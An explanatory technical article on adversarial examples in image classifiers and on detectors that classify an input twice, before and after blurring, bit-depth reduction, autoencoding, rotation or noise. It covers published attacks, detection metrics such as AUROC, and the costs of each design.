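# Detecting adversarial examples by reclassifying modified inputs

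## Adversarial examples and the idea of classifying an input twice

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, although a person would still recognise it easily. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the best-known one, a photograph of a panda with a faint pattern added. The pattern changes no pixel by more than the smallest brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image. GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, labelled the altered picture a gibbon with high confidence.

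One family of detectors tries to catch adversarial examples by classifying each input twice. The system classifies the original input and a slightly modified copy, such as a blurred one, and raises an alarm if the two predictions disagree. This defence assumes that a mild blur removes the features that fooled the model but preserves the features that make a panda look like a panda.

### The classifier and the attacker's goal

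A classifier takes an input and returns one class from a fixed list. A neural network first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, which can be any number. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, so that the outputs are positive and add up to 1. People read these outputs as probabilities, and the class with the largest one is the prediction. If a network gives a picture the logits 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for lorry, the softmax probabilities are about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.01. The gap between the two highest logits, here 2, is the logit margin. For the prediction to change to dog, the cat logit must fall, the dog logit must rise, or both, by enough to close that gap.

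The attacker starts from an input x that the classifier g gets right, and looks for an altered input x′ that satisfies two conditions at once:

g(x′) ≠ g(x) and Δ(x, x′) ≤ ε

Here Δ measures how much the input has changed, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) gives this as the goal of an untargeted attack, in which any wrong class is enough. In a targeted attack, the altered input must be classified as a particular class t, so g(x′) = t replaces the first condition.

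The budget is a stand-in for human judgement, which is harder to formalize. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, include a human annotator in their definition as a second classifier whose answer must stay the same. An attack program cannot consult a person at every step, so researchers cap the size of the change and assume that a small enough change won't affect human judgement. The cap works tolerably well for faint noise but badly for a bright sticker, which anyone would notice but most people would ignore when classifying the image.

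Researchers measure the size of a change in three common ways, and a small example shows how they differ. In a grey image of three by three pixels, brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. One attacker shifts all nine pixels by 0.1, and another shifts only one pixel, by 0.3.

| Measure | What it records | Nine pixels shifted by 0.1 | One pixel shifted by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | Largest change to any pixel | 0.1 | 0.3 |
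| L2 | Square root of the summed squared changes | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| L0 | Number of pixels changed | 9 | 1 |

The faint change to the whole picture fits within an L-infinity budget of 0.1, but the single strong dot does not. Only the dot fits within an L0 budget of one pixel. Both changes are the same size in L2. Real attacks differ in the same way. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, Xu and colleagues ran an L-infinity attack that altered 99% of the pixels, each by no more than about 0.008. An L0 attack on the same model altered about 2% of the pixels, some of them by 0.65.

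Goodfellow and colleagues use a simple sum to explain why shifts as small as 0.008 matter. Suppose a score is a weighted total of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. An attacker who changes every pixel by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the score by εmn. This effect grows with the number of pixels, while the change to each pixel stays too small to see. Random noise of the same strength has very little effect because it lowers the score at about as many pixels as it raises it, so the changes mostly cancel. The attack depends on thousands of tiny changes all moving the score in the same direction, so one might expect a blur to disrupt it.

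### Six attacks, and two ways to treat a budget

Six attacks recur throughout this literature. All of them use the model's gradient, which tells the attacker how each pixel should move to make the model more wrong. They differ in when they stop. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, sort attacks into those that cause the largest error they can within a fixed budget and those that look for the smallest change that causes any error. Three of the six spend a fixed budget:

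- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step in which every pixel moves by ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
- BIM, the basic iterative method, comes from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*. It takes many small steps of the FGSM kind and after each one clips the image back to within ε of the original.
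- PGD, projected gradient descent, works like BIM but starts from a random point inside the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted it 100,000 times around each of a handful of images and kept arriving at similar losses (the loss is the model's numerical error). They took this as a reason to treat PGD as a stand-in for any attack that works from gradients alone.

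The other three look for the smallest successful change:

- DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, treats the boundaries between classes as flat, steps to the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes. It then lengthens the whole change by 2% to make sure of landing on the far side.
- JSMA, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack of Papernot and colleagues, picks out the most influential pixels and changes them heavily, a few at a time, until the target class wins.
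- The Carlini-Wagner attacks, which Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built in L0, L2 and L-infinity versions, search for a small change that still gets the target class predicted. The L2 version trades the size of the change against a term that rewards the wrong logit.

The difference matters a lot to a defender who plans to disturb the input. DeepFool stops just past the boundary, where the logit margin is close to zero and almost any disturbance might change the prediction back. BIM and PGD keep raising the loss after the label changes, until the budget runs out. In CIFAR-10 tests by Xu and colleagues, the model's average confidence on the attacked images was 73% for DeepFool and 95% for BIM.

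The division is not strict, though. The L2 Carlini-Wagner attack reached about 98% in the same tests, because Xu and colleagues had set the attacks to produce confident mistakes where the settings allowed it. A smallest-change attack can aim for the smallest change that produces a confident mistake, and the resulting example then no longer sits on the boundary. A reader can therefore learn little from an attack's name without knowing its settings.

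### The defence and its two conditions

Stripped of variations, the defence runs as follows.

1. Classify the input and keep the prediction.
2. Modify a copy of the input. A fixed modification that removes detail, such as fewer colour levels or smoothing, is a squeezer.
3. Classify the copy with the same model.
4. Compare the two predictions. If they differ by more than a chosen threshold, raise an alarm. Otherwise, accept the original prediction.

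Much of the scheme's appeal is that the model needs no retraining. Xu and colleagues state that, for it to work, the modification must reverse the attack's effect on an adversarial example and leave the prediction on a legitimate input largely unchanged. Together these two conditions make up the fragility premise. Either can fail without the other, since an attack may survive blurring, or blurring may make the model misclassify legitimate images.

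The conditions also conflict. Without any squeezer, the CIFAR-10 model that Xu and colleagues tested classified 94.8% of legitimate images and 2.3% of attacked images correctly. Cutting each colour channel from 8 bits to 5 left accuracy on legitimate images almost unchanged, at 94.6%, but raised accuracy on attacked images to only 20.6%. Median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of a small neighbourhood, raised accuracy on attacked images to 77.3% but lowered it on legitimate images to 89.3%. Much of the design work on this family of methods aims for a better trade-off.

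Those percentages count recovered labels, and recovering the correct label is harder than detecting an attack. If an attacker gets a picture of a cat classified as "dog", and blurring changes the label to "fox", the correct label has not been recovered, but a detector that compares the labels before and after blurring still flags the picture. When blurring does restore "cat", the label has also changed, so this detector catches every example whose label is recovered. Detection alone doesn't provide the correct label, so the system has to respond in some other way. Xu and colleagues mention a drone that flies back to base, and an online service that works out which client is sending the attacks.

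### Where the idea came from

The observation behind the defence came from a 2016 study of attacks, in which Kurakin and colleagues tested whether adversarial images still worked after being printed and photographed with a phone. They defined the destruction rate as the share of images that return to the correct class once transformed, counting only images that the model classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. With a budget of 16 out of 255 brightness levels, the destruction rate under photography was 12.5% for FGSM, 40.4% for BIM and 72.2% for a BIM variant that aims for the class the model considers least likely. Since all three attacks had the same budget, the budget alone does not determine how fragile an attack is. Kurakin and colleagues attributed the difference to the subtler patterns that the iterative attacks use.

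Digital changes had similar effects, and no transformation destroyed all the adversarial images. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed up to 80–90% of the images from iterative attacks, while changes in brightness and contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the FGSM and BIM images.

One result in the study suggests that high-confidence errors are not always more robust, contrary to the explanation based on margins. When Kurakin and colleagues kept only images that the model misclassified with at least 80% confidence, the destruction rate for BIM at that budget rose from 40.4% to 60.0%. They suggest that the iterative attacks produced high-confidence errors through fine adjustments that a camera cannot preserve. Each experiment used only 102 images, so the size of the gap is somewhat uncertain.

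In 2017 two groups independently used this observation to build detectors. Xu and colleagues used fixed squeezers and named the method feature squeezing, while Meng and Chen trained a separate network to filter the image. Other detectors of the time compared the statistics of incoming data with those of normal data, or trained a second model on a set of adversarial examples. Making such a set takes considerable effort, and the detector may learn only the attacks it contains. Xu and colleagues did not need adversarial examples because they set their detection threshold using legitimate images.

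The approach is still in use. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) proposes a detector that slides a blank window across the image and measures how much the prediction varies. *AEGIS* (2026) describes a growing body of work on the instability of adversarial examples under harmless transformations.

### Attacker types and detection measures

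A static attacker does not take the detector into account, but may still know every weight of the classifier, and usually does in published tests. An adaptive attacker also knows the detector, and designs an input that fools the model and passes the check. The field's history shows why the distinction matters. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, describe how researchers got around several defences shortly after a leading 2018 conference had accepted them. *GraphRectify* (2026) treats testing against adaptive attacks as a requirement for any detector, and such attacks have also defeated some detectors that reclassify inputs.

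Two rates describe how a detector performs at a given threshold. The detection rate is the share of successful adversarial examples (those that fool the model) that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate inputs that it flags. A detection rate means little on its own, because a detector that flags every input has a detection rate of 100%.

A detector with good detection and false positive rates can still raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. If 100 out of 100,000 inputs are adversarial, a detector with a detection rate of 85% and a false positive rate of 5% raises 85 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones.

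Changing the threshold to raise the detection rate also raises the false positive rate. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold, and the AUROC is the area under it. The AUROC also equals the probability that the detector rates a random attacked input as more suspicious than a random clean one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

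AUROCs below 0.5 also occur and can be informative. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) attacked images with PGD at a budget of 2/255 and first tried to detect them by the model's low confidence. The AUROC was 0.37, which means that the model tended to be more confident about the attacked images than about the clean ones. A score based on how well predictions held up under six mild changes, including blur and a small rotation, had an AUROC of 0.83. This improvement is roughly the argument for classifying an input twice, at least against a static attacker. AUROC is an imperfect summary, however, because it averages over every threshold, including many that produce too many false alarms to be practical.

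### What the different kinds of evidence can establish

A test with static attackers can show that the changes made by existing attack programs are fragile, but not that every change available to an attacker is. Tests with adaptive attackers can settle that question for a given detector only if the attack succeeds, which proves that an input within the budget beats the defence. If the attack fails, the defence may be strong or the search may have been poor. Carlini and Wagner point out that an attack only ever gives an upper bound on robustness, and that a weak attack gives a useless one. Proving a lower bound is much harder.

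Theoretical analysis can show when a changed prediction gives the defender information that the model's confidence did not, if the assumptions of the analysis hold. Patches and physical objects test the premise that adversarial examples are fragile, because their misleading features are large and designed to still work when captured by a camera. Experiments on text and speech test whether the premise extends to inputs that have no pixels to smooth.

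## How the detectors modify, reclassify and compare

The designer of a reclassification-based defence has to decide how to change the copy of the input, how to measure the difference between the two predictions, how to combine results from several copies, and how large a difference should raise an alarm. Feature squeezing uses about the simplest option for each, and most later designs change only one or two of its choices.

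### The three squeezers

For CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues settled on a combination of bit-depth reduction, median smoothing and a method called non-local means.

Bit-depth reduction allows each pixel fewer possible values. An ordinary image uses 8 bits per colour channel, which gives 256 levels. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, reduction to i bits works as follows:

1. Multiply the value by 2^i − 1.
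2. Round the result to the nearest whole number.
3. Divide by 2^i − 1.

At 5 bits the multiplier is 31. A pixel of 0.600 becomes 18.6, rounds to 19 and comes back as 0.613. Suppose a faint L-infinity attack raises the pixel by 0.008, to 0.608. That becomes 18.85, which also rounds to 19 and comes back as 0.613, so the rounding has removed the attacker's change.

Rounding can also enlarge a change. A pixel of 0.596 becomes 18.48 and rounds down to 18, which gives 0.581. If the attacker raises the pixel by the same 0.008, it becomes 18.72 and rounds up to 19, which gives 0.613. The change is now 0.032, the distance between neighbouring levels. If pixel values are spread evenly between the levels, about a quarter of them cross a rounding point, and each of those moves four times as far as the attacker moved it. Rounding therefore leaves the average change over the whole image the same.

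Goodfellow and colleagues explained faint attacks as small changes to many pixels that add up in a weighted sum. On that account, rounding would leave the attack's total effect roughly intact but spread it less evenly across the pixels. So on photographs, bit-depth reduction probably works only partly by deleting a faint attack, and may work more by disrupting a pattern that the attacker had tuned finely to the network.

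Handwritten digits are an easier case because most pixels in MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of digits, are close to black or white. Xu and colleagues reduced each pixel to a single bit, so values below 0.5 become 0 and values above it become 1. A pixel that started below 0.2 or above 0.8 stays on the same side of the cutoff even if an attacker shifts it by 0.3, which is a large change by the standards of this field.

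Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the middle value from a small window of pixels. Xu and colleagues mostly used a two-by-two window and took the larger of the two middle values. If a window holds 0.30, 0.31, 0.32 and a bright dot of 0.95, the result is 0.32, which removes the dot. An ordinary average would give 0.47 and leave a smudge. The median also keeps the edges of objects fairly sharp, because it picks a value from one side of the edge instead of blending the two sides.

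For each small patch of the image, non-local means searches a larger area for similar patches and replaces the original with a weighted average of them. Noise that differs from patch to patch tends to cancel out, while whatever the patches have in common remains. Xu and colleagues write the filter's three settings as a string of numbers, so "13-3-2" means a search area of 13 by 13 pixels, patches of 3 by 3 pixels and a filter strength of 2. They did not use the filter on MNIST, where a patch of a digit has few similar patches to average with.

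The squeezers tend to suit different attacks. An L0 attack may change a pixel by 0.65, which is about 20 levels at 5 bits, so rounding removes very little of the change. The median filter removes such a pixel completely if its neighbours are clean. It can be less effective against a faint change to the whole image. If an attacker raises all four pixels in a window by 0.008, their median also rises by 0.008. But the filter breaks up the pattern where neighbouring pixels move in opposite directions, and on CIFAR-10 it was the best single squeezer against nearly every attack that Xu and colleagues tried, including faint ones.

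The median filter can fail when altered pixels sit close together. If a four-pixel window contains two bright dots, with values of say 0.31, 0.32, 0.95 and 0.95, the two middle values are 0.32 and 0.95. The filter takes the greater, so the bright value remains. The filter would remove two black dots, however. A three-by-three window can remove any four altered pixels out of nine, but it also blurs the legitimate content more.

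### From two predictions to an alarm

Xu and colleagues advise against classifying only the squeezed copy, because an attacker can exploit the squeezer. For example, an image whose pixels are all either 0.49 or 0.51 looks uniformly grey to a person, but a 1-bit filter turns it into whatever black-and-white picture the attacker chose. Comparing the predictions for the original and squeezed images exposes this attack, since the classifier is unlikely to give the same answer for a grey square as for a clear digit.

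To compare the predictions, Xu and colleagues use the L1 distance, a form of prediction distance. It is the sum, over all classes, of the absolute difference between the probability before squeezing and the probability after it. Take a classifier with three classes, cat, dog and lorry, and a picture of a cat that an attacker has turned into a "dog":

| | Cat | Dog | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before squeezing | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
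| After squeezing | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Absolute difference | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.00 |

The distance is 1.76. The largest possible value is 2, reached when each prediction puts all its probability on a single class and the two classes differ. The threshold for CIFAR-10 was 1.1402, so the detector would flag this picture. An ordinary cat picture whose probabilities went from (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) to (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) would score 0.30 and pass.

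With several squeezers, the detector computes a distance for each and uses the largest as its score. If bit-depth reduction gives 0.20, median smoothing 1.76 and non-local means 0.90, the score is 1.76. The detector uses the largest because the defender doesn't know which attack to expect, and the squeezer that suits the attack should produce the highest score. The drawback is that a legitimate image is scored by whichever squeezer damages it most.

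To set the threshold, Xu and colleagues scored a set of legitimate images and chose a value that no more than 5% exceeded, which should give a false positive rate of about 5% on similar images. For CIFAR-10 they used roughly 550 legitimate images, half of a set of 1,100. The threshold is therefore less precise than its decimal places suggest, because it depends on only the 27 or so highest scores.

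Xu and colleagues used adversarial examples at an earlier stage, to choose the squeezers. They tried several combinations on each dataset and kept the one that detected the most attacks. An operator who has no adversarial examples can still set a threshold, but has to rely on the choice of squeezers without testing it.

The thresholds also reflect how much each squeezer disturbs legitimate images. On CIFAR-10, 5-bit reduction alone needed a threshold of 0.3301 and the non-local filter 0.2910, while the median filter needed 1.1296. The combined threshold, 1.1402, is barely higher than the median filter's, so the most disruptive squeezer largely determines the threshold for all three. If bit-depth reduction shifted the model's prediction for an image by 0.9, that shift would trigger a detector that used only that squeezer, but not the combined one. Xu and colleagues suggest that a separate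 threshold for each squeezer might work better.

On MNIST, the combined threshold was only 0.0029, because squeezing hardly affects the classifier's predictions on clean digits. Each combination of classifier and squeezers needs its own threshold.

### Other ways to change the copy

Researchers have since tried most standard image-processing operations. *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Effect of Image Transformation in Adversarial Detection* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) divides them into changes to pixel values and changes to pixel positions. The first group includes noise, smoothing, bit-depth reduction and methods such as JPEG compression that discard high-frequency detail. The second consists of shifts, reflections, rotations, shears and scaling.

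A trained network can also modify the input. Meng and Chen (2017), in *Two-Pronged Defense against Adversarial Examples*, built a system called MagNet around an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a simpler internal representation. They trained it only on normal images, to minimize the average squared difference between input and output. They reasoned that normal images occupy a small region of the space of all possible images. An autoencoder that has learned this region should reproduce a normal image closely and pull an unusual image back towards that region.

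MagNet uses its reconstruction of the input in three ways. If the reconstruction differs too much from the input, MagNet rejects the input without running the classifier. Another detector classifies both the input and the reconstruction, and rejects the input if the predictions differ too much. If the input passes these checks, MagNet outputs the classifier's label for the reconstruction, whereas feature squeezing keeps the prediction on the original input.

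The two checks suit attacks that alter the image by different amounts. A heavily altered image should have a large reconstruction error, while a lightly altered one may pass that check but still get a different prediction after the autoencoder cleans it up. Meng and Chen used the prediction check only on CIFAR-10. On MNIST they found the reconstruction error and the cleaned-up image sufficient, so that version of MagNet is not strictly a reclassification-based detector, although people often discuss it as one.

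In *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2017) objected that a fixed squeezer treats a handwritten digit and a street scene in the same way. In their example, an FGSM attack had to be at least 50 times stronger to fool a classifier on a simple digit than on a colour photograph. A simple image therefore needs heavy denoising, which it can tolerate because a digit is still recognisable in pure black and white.

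Their detector chooses the strength by the image's entropy, a measure of how varied its brightness levels are. If p_i is the share of pixels at level i, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

An image that is half black and half white has an entropy of 1, and one that uses all 256 levels equally has an entropy of 8. For colour images, Liang and colleagues average the entropy of the three channels. The rules are short:

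| Entropy | Brightness levels kept | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | 2 | No |
| 4 to 5 | 4 | No |
| Above 5 | 6 | Yes |

The smoothing step averages each pixel with its neighbours in a 13-pixel cross, seven pixels wide and seven tall. To avoid blurring too much, the detector then keeps either the rounded value or the rounded-and-smoothed value for each pixel, whichever is closer to the original. It classifies the resulting image and raises an alarm if the label has changed.

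Liang and colleagues' detector can be used without prior knowledge of attacks, as they claim, but they used some knowledge of attacks to design it. They chose the entropy limits, the numbers of levels and the shape of the filter by testing them on FGSM examples, and later tested the method on other attacks as well.

### Moving the image instead of cleaning it

Noise reduction fits the idea that an attack depends on fine detail, but geometric changes are harder to explain that way. Mirroring an image keeps all of its detail, so it is not a squeezer, yet it often changes the prediction on an adversarial example.

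Tian, Yang and Cai (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples through Image Transformation*, suggest that an attack places its changes where they most affect the classifier. When the image moves, those changes fall somewhere else and may no longer push the prediction in the intended direction. On this view, an attack is fragile partly because its changes have to line up with the network, and removing detail is only one way to disturb that alignment.

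Their detector makes 45 versions of each image by combining nine positions with five rotations. The positions are the original and shifts of one or two pixels up, down, left or right. The rotations range from −30 to 30 degrees for digits and from −50 to 50 degrees for CIFAR-10 photographs. One of the 45 versions is the unmodified image. With ten classes, the classifier produces ten logits for each version, and the detector concatenates all 450.

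A small second network then classifies the 450 numbers as normal or adversarial. Tian and colleagues trained it on clean images and on examples from the Carlini-Wagner attack. This relaxes the second half of the fragility premise, that legitimate images keep their predicted class when modified. A rotation of 50 degrees causes the classifier to mislabel many legitimate photographs, so a detector that only compared predictions would raise many false alarms. A trained detector can still distinguish legitimate images from attacked ones as long as the two change in recognisably different ways.

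Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, use only one extra copy of the image. Their basic detector mirrors the image left to right, classifies the mirrored copy and applies a threshold to the difference between the two sets of class probabilities. They chose not to use a trained network to detect attacks, because an attacker who can fool one network may well fool a second.

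Many classifiers are trained on mirrored images, but Bahat and colleagues found that this made no meaningful difference to how well the detector worked when they compared two CIFAR-10 classifiers, one trained with mirrored images and one without. Their explanation is that such training teaches the network to label each version of a picture correctly, but doesn't force it to give both versions of a given picture the same probabilities.

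The same instability appears, though more weakly, when the classifier gets an ordinary photograph wrong. Bahat and colleagues use it to detect these natural errors as well as attacks. They add a trained network only for natural errors, reasoning that no adversary is trying to exploit its weaknesses in that case.

### Ways to measure the difference

Liang and colleagues check only whether the labels match, which ignores everything about the probabilities except which one is largest. Most of the other designs use more of the output. Their measures look quite different, but all of them change when probability moves from one class to another.

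MagNet uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence and Bahat and colleagues the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a prediction p on the original and q on the copy, the KL divergence is

KL(p, q) = Σ p_c ln(p_c / q_c)

where the sum runs over the classes c. It becomes large when a class that had a high probability in p has almost none in q. The order matters, and Bahat and colleagues put the original prediction first. The Jensen-Shannon divergence removes this asymmetry. It takes the average m of the two predictions, measures the KL divergence from each prediction to m, and averages the two results.

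For the attacked cat picture in the earlier example, the scores come out as follows.

| Score | Value | Possible range | Design that uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label match | Changed | Same or changed | Entropy-based denoising |
| L1 distance | 1.76 | 0 to 2 | Feature squeezing |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.50 | 0 to 0.69 | MagNet |
| KL divergence | 2.40 | 0 upwards, no limit | Mirror image |

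All four would probably flag this picture. Their results differ in less obvious cases, such as when the probabilities shift a lot but the label stays the same.

Any measure based on probabilities works poorly when the classifier is very confident, because a large change in the logits can leave the probabilities almost unchanged. Suppose the logits are (30, 10, 0) for the original and (22, 14, 0) for the copy. The logit margin falls from 20 to 8, but the softmax function gives the top class a probability of almost exactly 1 in the first case and 0.9997 in the second, so the distance between the predictions is close to zero.

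Meng and Chen solved this problem by dividing the logits by a constant, called the temperature, before applying the softmax. At a temperature of 10, the two predictions become (0.84, 0.11, 0.04) and (0.64, 0.29, 0.07), which are clearly different. Their CIFAR-10 system used two such detectors, with temperatures of 10 and 40.

### Noise as a probe

Like Tian and colleagues, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) use the logits instead of the softmax in *The Odds are Odd*. They modify the input by adding random noise. They observed that noise usually does not restore the correct label on an adversarial example, but tends to move the logits toward the original class, whereas on a normal image the logits move in no particular direction. A detector can look for this drift even if the label never changes.

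The test takes the predicted class y and compares it with every other class z. It starts from the gap between their logits:

f_{y,z}(x) = f_z(x) − f_y(x)

For each class z other than the predicted class y, the detector computes the gap between z's score and y's score. The gap is negative as long as y's score is higher. The detector adds noise to the image many times and averages the change in the gap. Some pairs of classes are easy to confuse, and their gap changes a lot under noise even on clean images, so the detector normalizes the change separately for each pair. It subtracts the average change seen on clean images with that pair and divides by the standard deviation. If the result exceeds the pair's threshold for any class z, the detector flags the image.

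Suppose an attacker has altered a picture of a panda so that the classifier gives gibbon a logit of 10 and panda a logit of 7. The gap, panda minus gibbon, is −3. Adding noise changes the average logits to 9 for gibbon and 8.2 for panda, so the gap shrinks to −0.8, a change of 2.2. If noise changes this gap by 0.3 on average for clean pictures of gibbons, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standardised score is (2.2 − 0.3) / 0.5 = 3.8. That is far outside the normal range, even though the label is still "gibbon" and comparing labels would have missed the attack. The gap also moves towards panda, the class the attacker was trying to hide, so Roth and colleagues can use the change to propose a corrected label.

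They describe the test as independent of any particular attack, but they set its thresholds on a mixture of clean and attacked images to detect as many attacks as possible within a fixed false positive rate. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), a comparison of defences, notes that other researchers later built attacks specifically against this test.

An attacker who knows about a noise test can push the image so far into the wrong class that noise no longer changes the prediction. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, designed their detector to counter this attack. They start from two facts about natural images. Random noise rarely changes the prediction, yet an attack needs only a few steps to change it. Both can be true because wrong classes are close by, but only in a few directions that random noise is unlikely to hit.

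Their detector checks for both properties. It adds Gaussian noise to the incoming image and measures the L1 distance between the predictions before and after, much as feature squeezing does. It then runs two attacks on the image, one targeting a particular wrong class and one allowing any other class, and counts the steps each needs to change the label. The detector rejects the image if the noise changes the prediction too much or if either attack needs too many steps. An adversarial example just over the boundary should fail the noise check, and one deep inside the wrong class should need too many attack steps.

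Some of the measurements by Roth and colleagues are consistent with this. On CIFAR-10, they found that the average L2 distance to the nearest boundary was 0.27 for natural images and 0.37 for PGD examples. They took this small difference as evidence that distance to the boundary does not distinguish adversarial examples from natural images. Yu and colleagues would partly agree, since they rely on the distance only against attackers who have deliberately moved their examples further past the boundary.

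The two properties don't always hold. Yu and colleagues found that their CIFAR-10 classifier tolerated only a tenth as much noise as their classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They also expect natural images to lie further from the boundaries when the images are as small as CIFAR-10's. They recommend the detector only where both properties hold.

### Combining several copies

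Liu and colleagues tested transformations one at a time and concluded that none can detect every kind of attack. Most designs therefore use several transformations and need a rule for combining the results.

Taking the maximum score, as feature squeezing does, is equivalent to raising an alarm if any score passes a common threshold. Yu and colleagues also raise an alarm if any score is too high, but they use a separate threshold for each measurement, a refinement that Xu and colleagues had suggested. Roth and colleagues run their test with several types and strengths of noise and take a majority vote. A single unlucky modification is less likely to change the result of a majority vote, but the vote will miss an attack that only one modification can expose.

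Alternatively, a network can learn the rule. AdvJudge, by Liu and colleagues, takes the scores from nine transformations and classifies the image as clean or adversarial. Unlike a maximum, such a network can learn which scores are reliable and when, but it needs attacked images for training. Liu and colleagues used 1,440 clean images and 480 from each of three attacks (FGSM, BIM and Carlini-Wagner).

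Recent detectors still use many of these methods. Kalita and Singh used six mild changes in 2026, drawn from both of the groups that Liu and colleagues distinguish. The 2025 detector slides a blank window across the picture, so each copy lacks a different part. Both detectors use simple, fixed modifications, whereas MagNet used a trained one, and both examine predictions across a whole set of copies. This is closer to Tian and colleagues' use of 45 versions than to a single before-and-after comparison. The score is still coarse if the detector keeps only the labels, because a vote count over K copies has only K + 1 possible values.

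### What each design costs

The amount of computation at run time depends mainly on how many times the classifier processes each input. An undefended system needs one pass. The table lists the number of passes each design needs, including the one on the original image, and what the defender has to prepare in advance.

| Design | Classifier passes per input | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror image | 2 | One threshold |
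| Entropy-based denoising | 2 | Settings tuned on clean and FGSM images |
| MagNet (CIFAR-10 version) | At least 2, plus the autoencoders | Autoencoders and thresholds from clean images |
| Feature squeezing, three squeezers | 4 | One threshold from clean images |
| AdvJudge | 10 | Network trained on clean and attacked images |
| Shifts and rotations | 45 | Network trained on clean and attacked images |
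| Logit shifts under noise | 256 per noise setting, plus 1 | Clean statistics for each pair of classes, thresholds from clean and attacked images |
| Noise plus attack steps | Varies with the image | Three thresholds |

The last design is slow because each step of an attack needs a gradient, which requires a backward pass through the network as well as a forward one. Yu and colleagues found that checking a clean ImageNet photograph took about 5 seconds. The noise check took 0.07 seconds and the attack towards a chosen class took 0.4 seconds. The attack towards any other class took nearly all the rest, because its step limit has to be high to avoid rejecting legitimate images.

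Roth and colleagues report that using a single well-chosen type and strength of noise, with fewer draws, made their test about ten times faster without a large loss in performance.

The amount of preparation varies just as widely. Feature squeezing needs a few hundred clean images and no training. MagNet's autoencoders are far smaller than a modern classifier, but Meng and Chen trained them for 400 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set. The defender can reuse them with a different classifier for the same kind of image, because their training doesn't involve the classifier.

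Detectors that learn from attacked images take the longest to prepare. Tian and colleagues attacked every image in the training set, using three confidence levels. Xu and colleagues measured about 10 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack on a different network. At that rate, attacking 50,000 images once each, one after another, would take about six days. A new classifier would require a new set of attacked images.

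Liang and colleagues argue that their detector's running time is negligible because it takes less than a second, while a Carlini-Wagner attack on one ImageNet photograph can take five minutes or more. This comparison somewhat understates the defender's work, because the defender has to check every image that arrives, while an attacker processes only the images being attacked. For a service that receives 100,000 images, a mirror-image check adds 100,000 classifications, and the noise test adds 25.6 million with just one noise setting.

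## What a label match, a vote count or a distance can measure

A detector that checks only whether the label changed gives every input one of two scores. Apart from flagging everything or nothing, the defender can only flag every change, which gives a single detection rate and a single false positive rate. If blurring changes the label on 10% of clean images and that is too many false alarms, the defender can't fix the problem by adjusting a threshold and must try a milder blur.

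### The AUROC of a yes-or-no score

Such a score still has an AUROC. Write D for the detection rate and F for the false positive rate, and pick one attacked input and one clean input at random. The detector ranks the pair correctly if it flags the attacked input and passes the clean one, which happens with probability D(1 − F). If it flags both or passes both, the scores tie and the pair counts as half. Adding these up gives

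AUROC = D(1 − F) + ½[DF + (1 − D)(1 − F)] = (1 + D − F)/2

With a detection rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.10, the detector ranks 72% of pairs correctly and ties on 26%, so the AUROC is 0.72 + 0.13 = 0.85.

In *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, Muschelli (2019) derives the same formula for medical tests and shows how much ties contribute to the result. If ties get no credit, the AUROC is D(1 − F), or 0.72 in this example. Muschelli ran one small dataset through common statistics packages in R, Python, SAS and Stata. Nearly all gave ties half credit and returned 0.604, but one Stata command gave them no credit and returned 0.364.

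The formula also depends only on the difference between the two rates, so an AUROC of 0.85 could describe a detector that catches 70% of attacks with no false alarms or one that catches every attack but flags 30% of clean inputs. Most operators could use the first, but the second raises so many false alarms that they would soon switch it off.

### Comparing it with a continuous score

A detector that gives a continuous score can have a higher AUROC than the label match even if both detect 80% of attacks at a false positive rate of 10%. If its scores for clean and attacked inputs follow two bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is about 0.93, which is 0.08 higher than the label match's. The AUROCs differ because the label match has only one operating point, so its ROC curve consists of two straight lines that meet there, while the other detector's curve passes through the same point and lies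 above the lines on either side.

Part of that gap reflects a real advantage of the rival detector, which has more settings. Its operator can lower the false positive rate to 1% and still detect about 42% of attacks. With a label match, the operator can reach 1% only by ignoring nine out of ten alarms at random, which cuts the detection rate to 8%.

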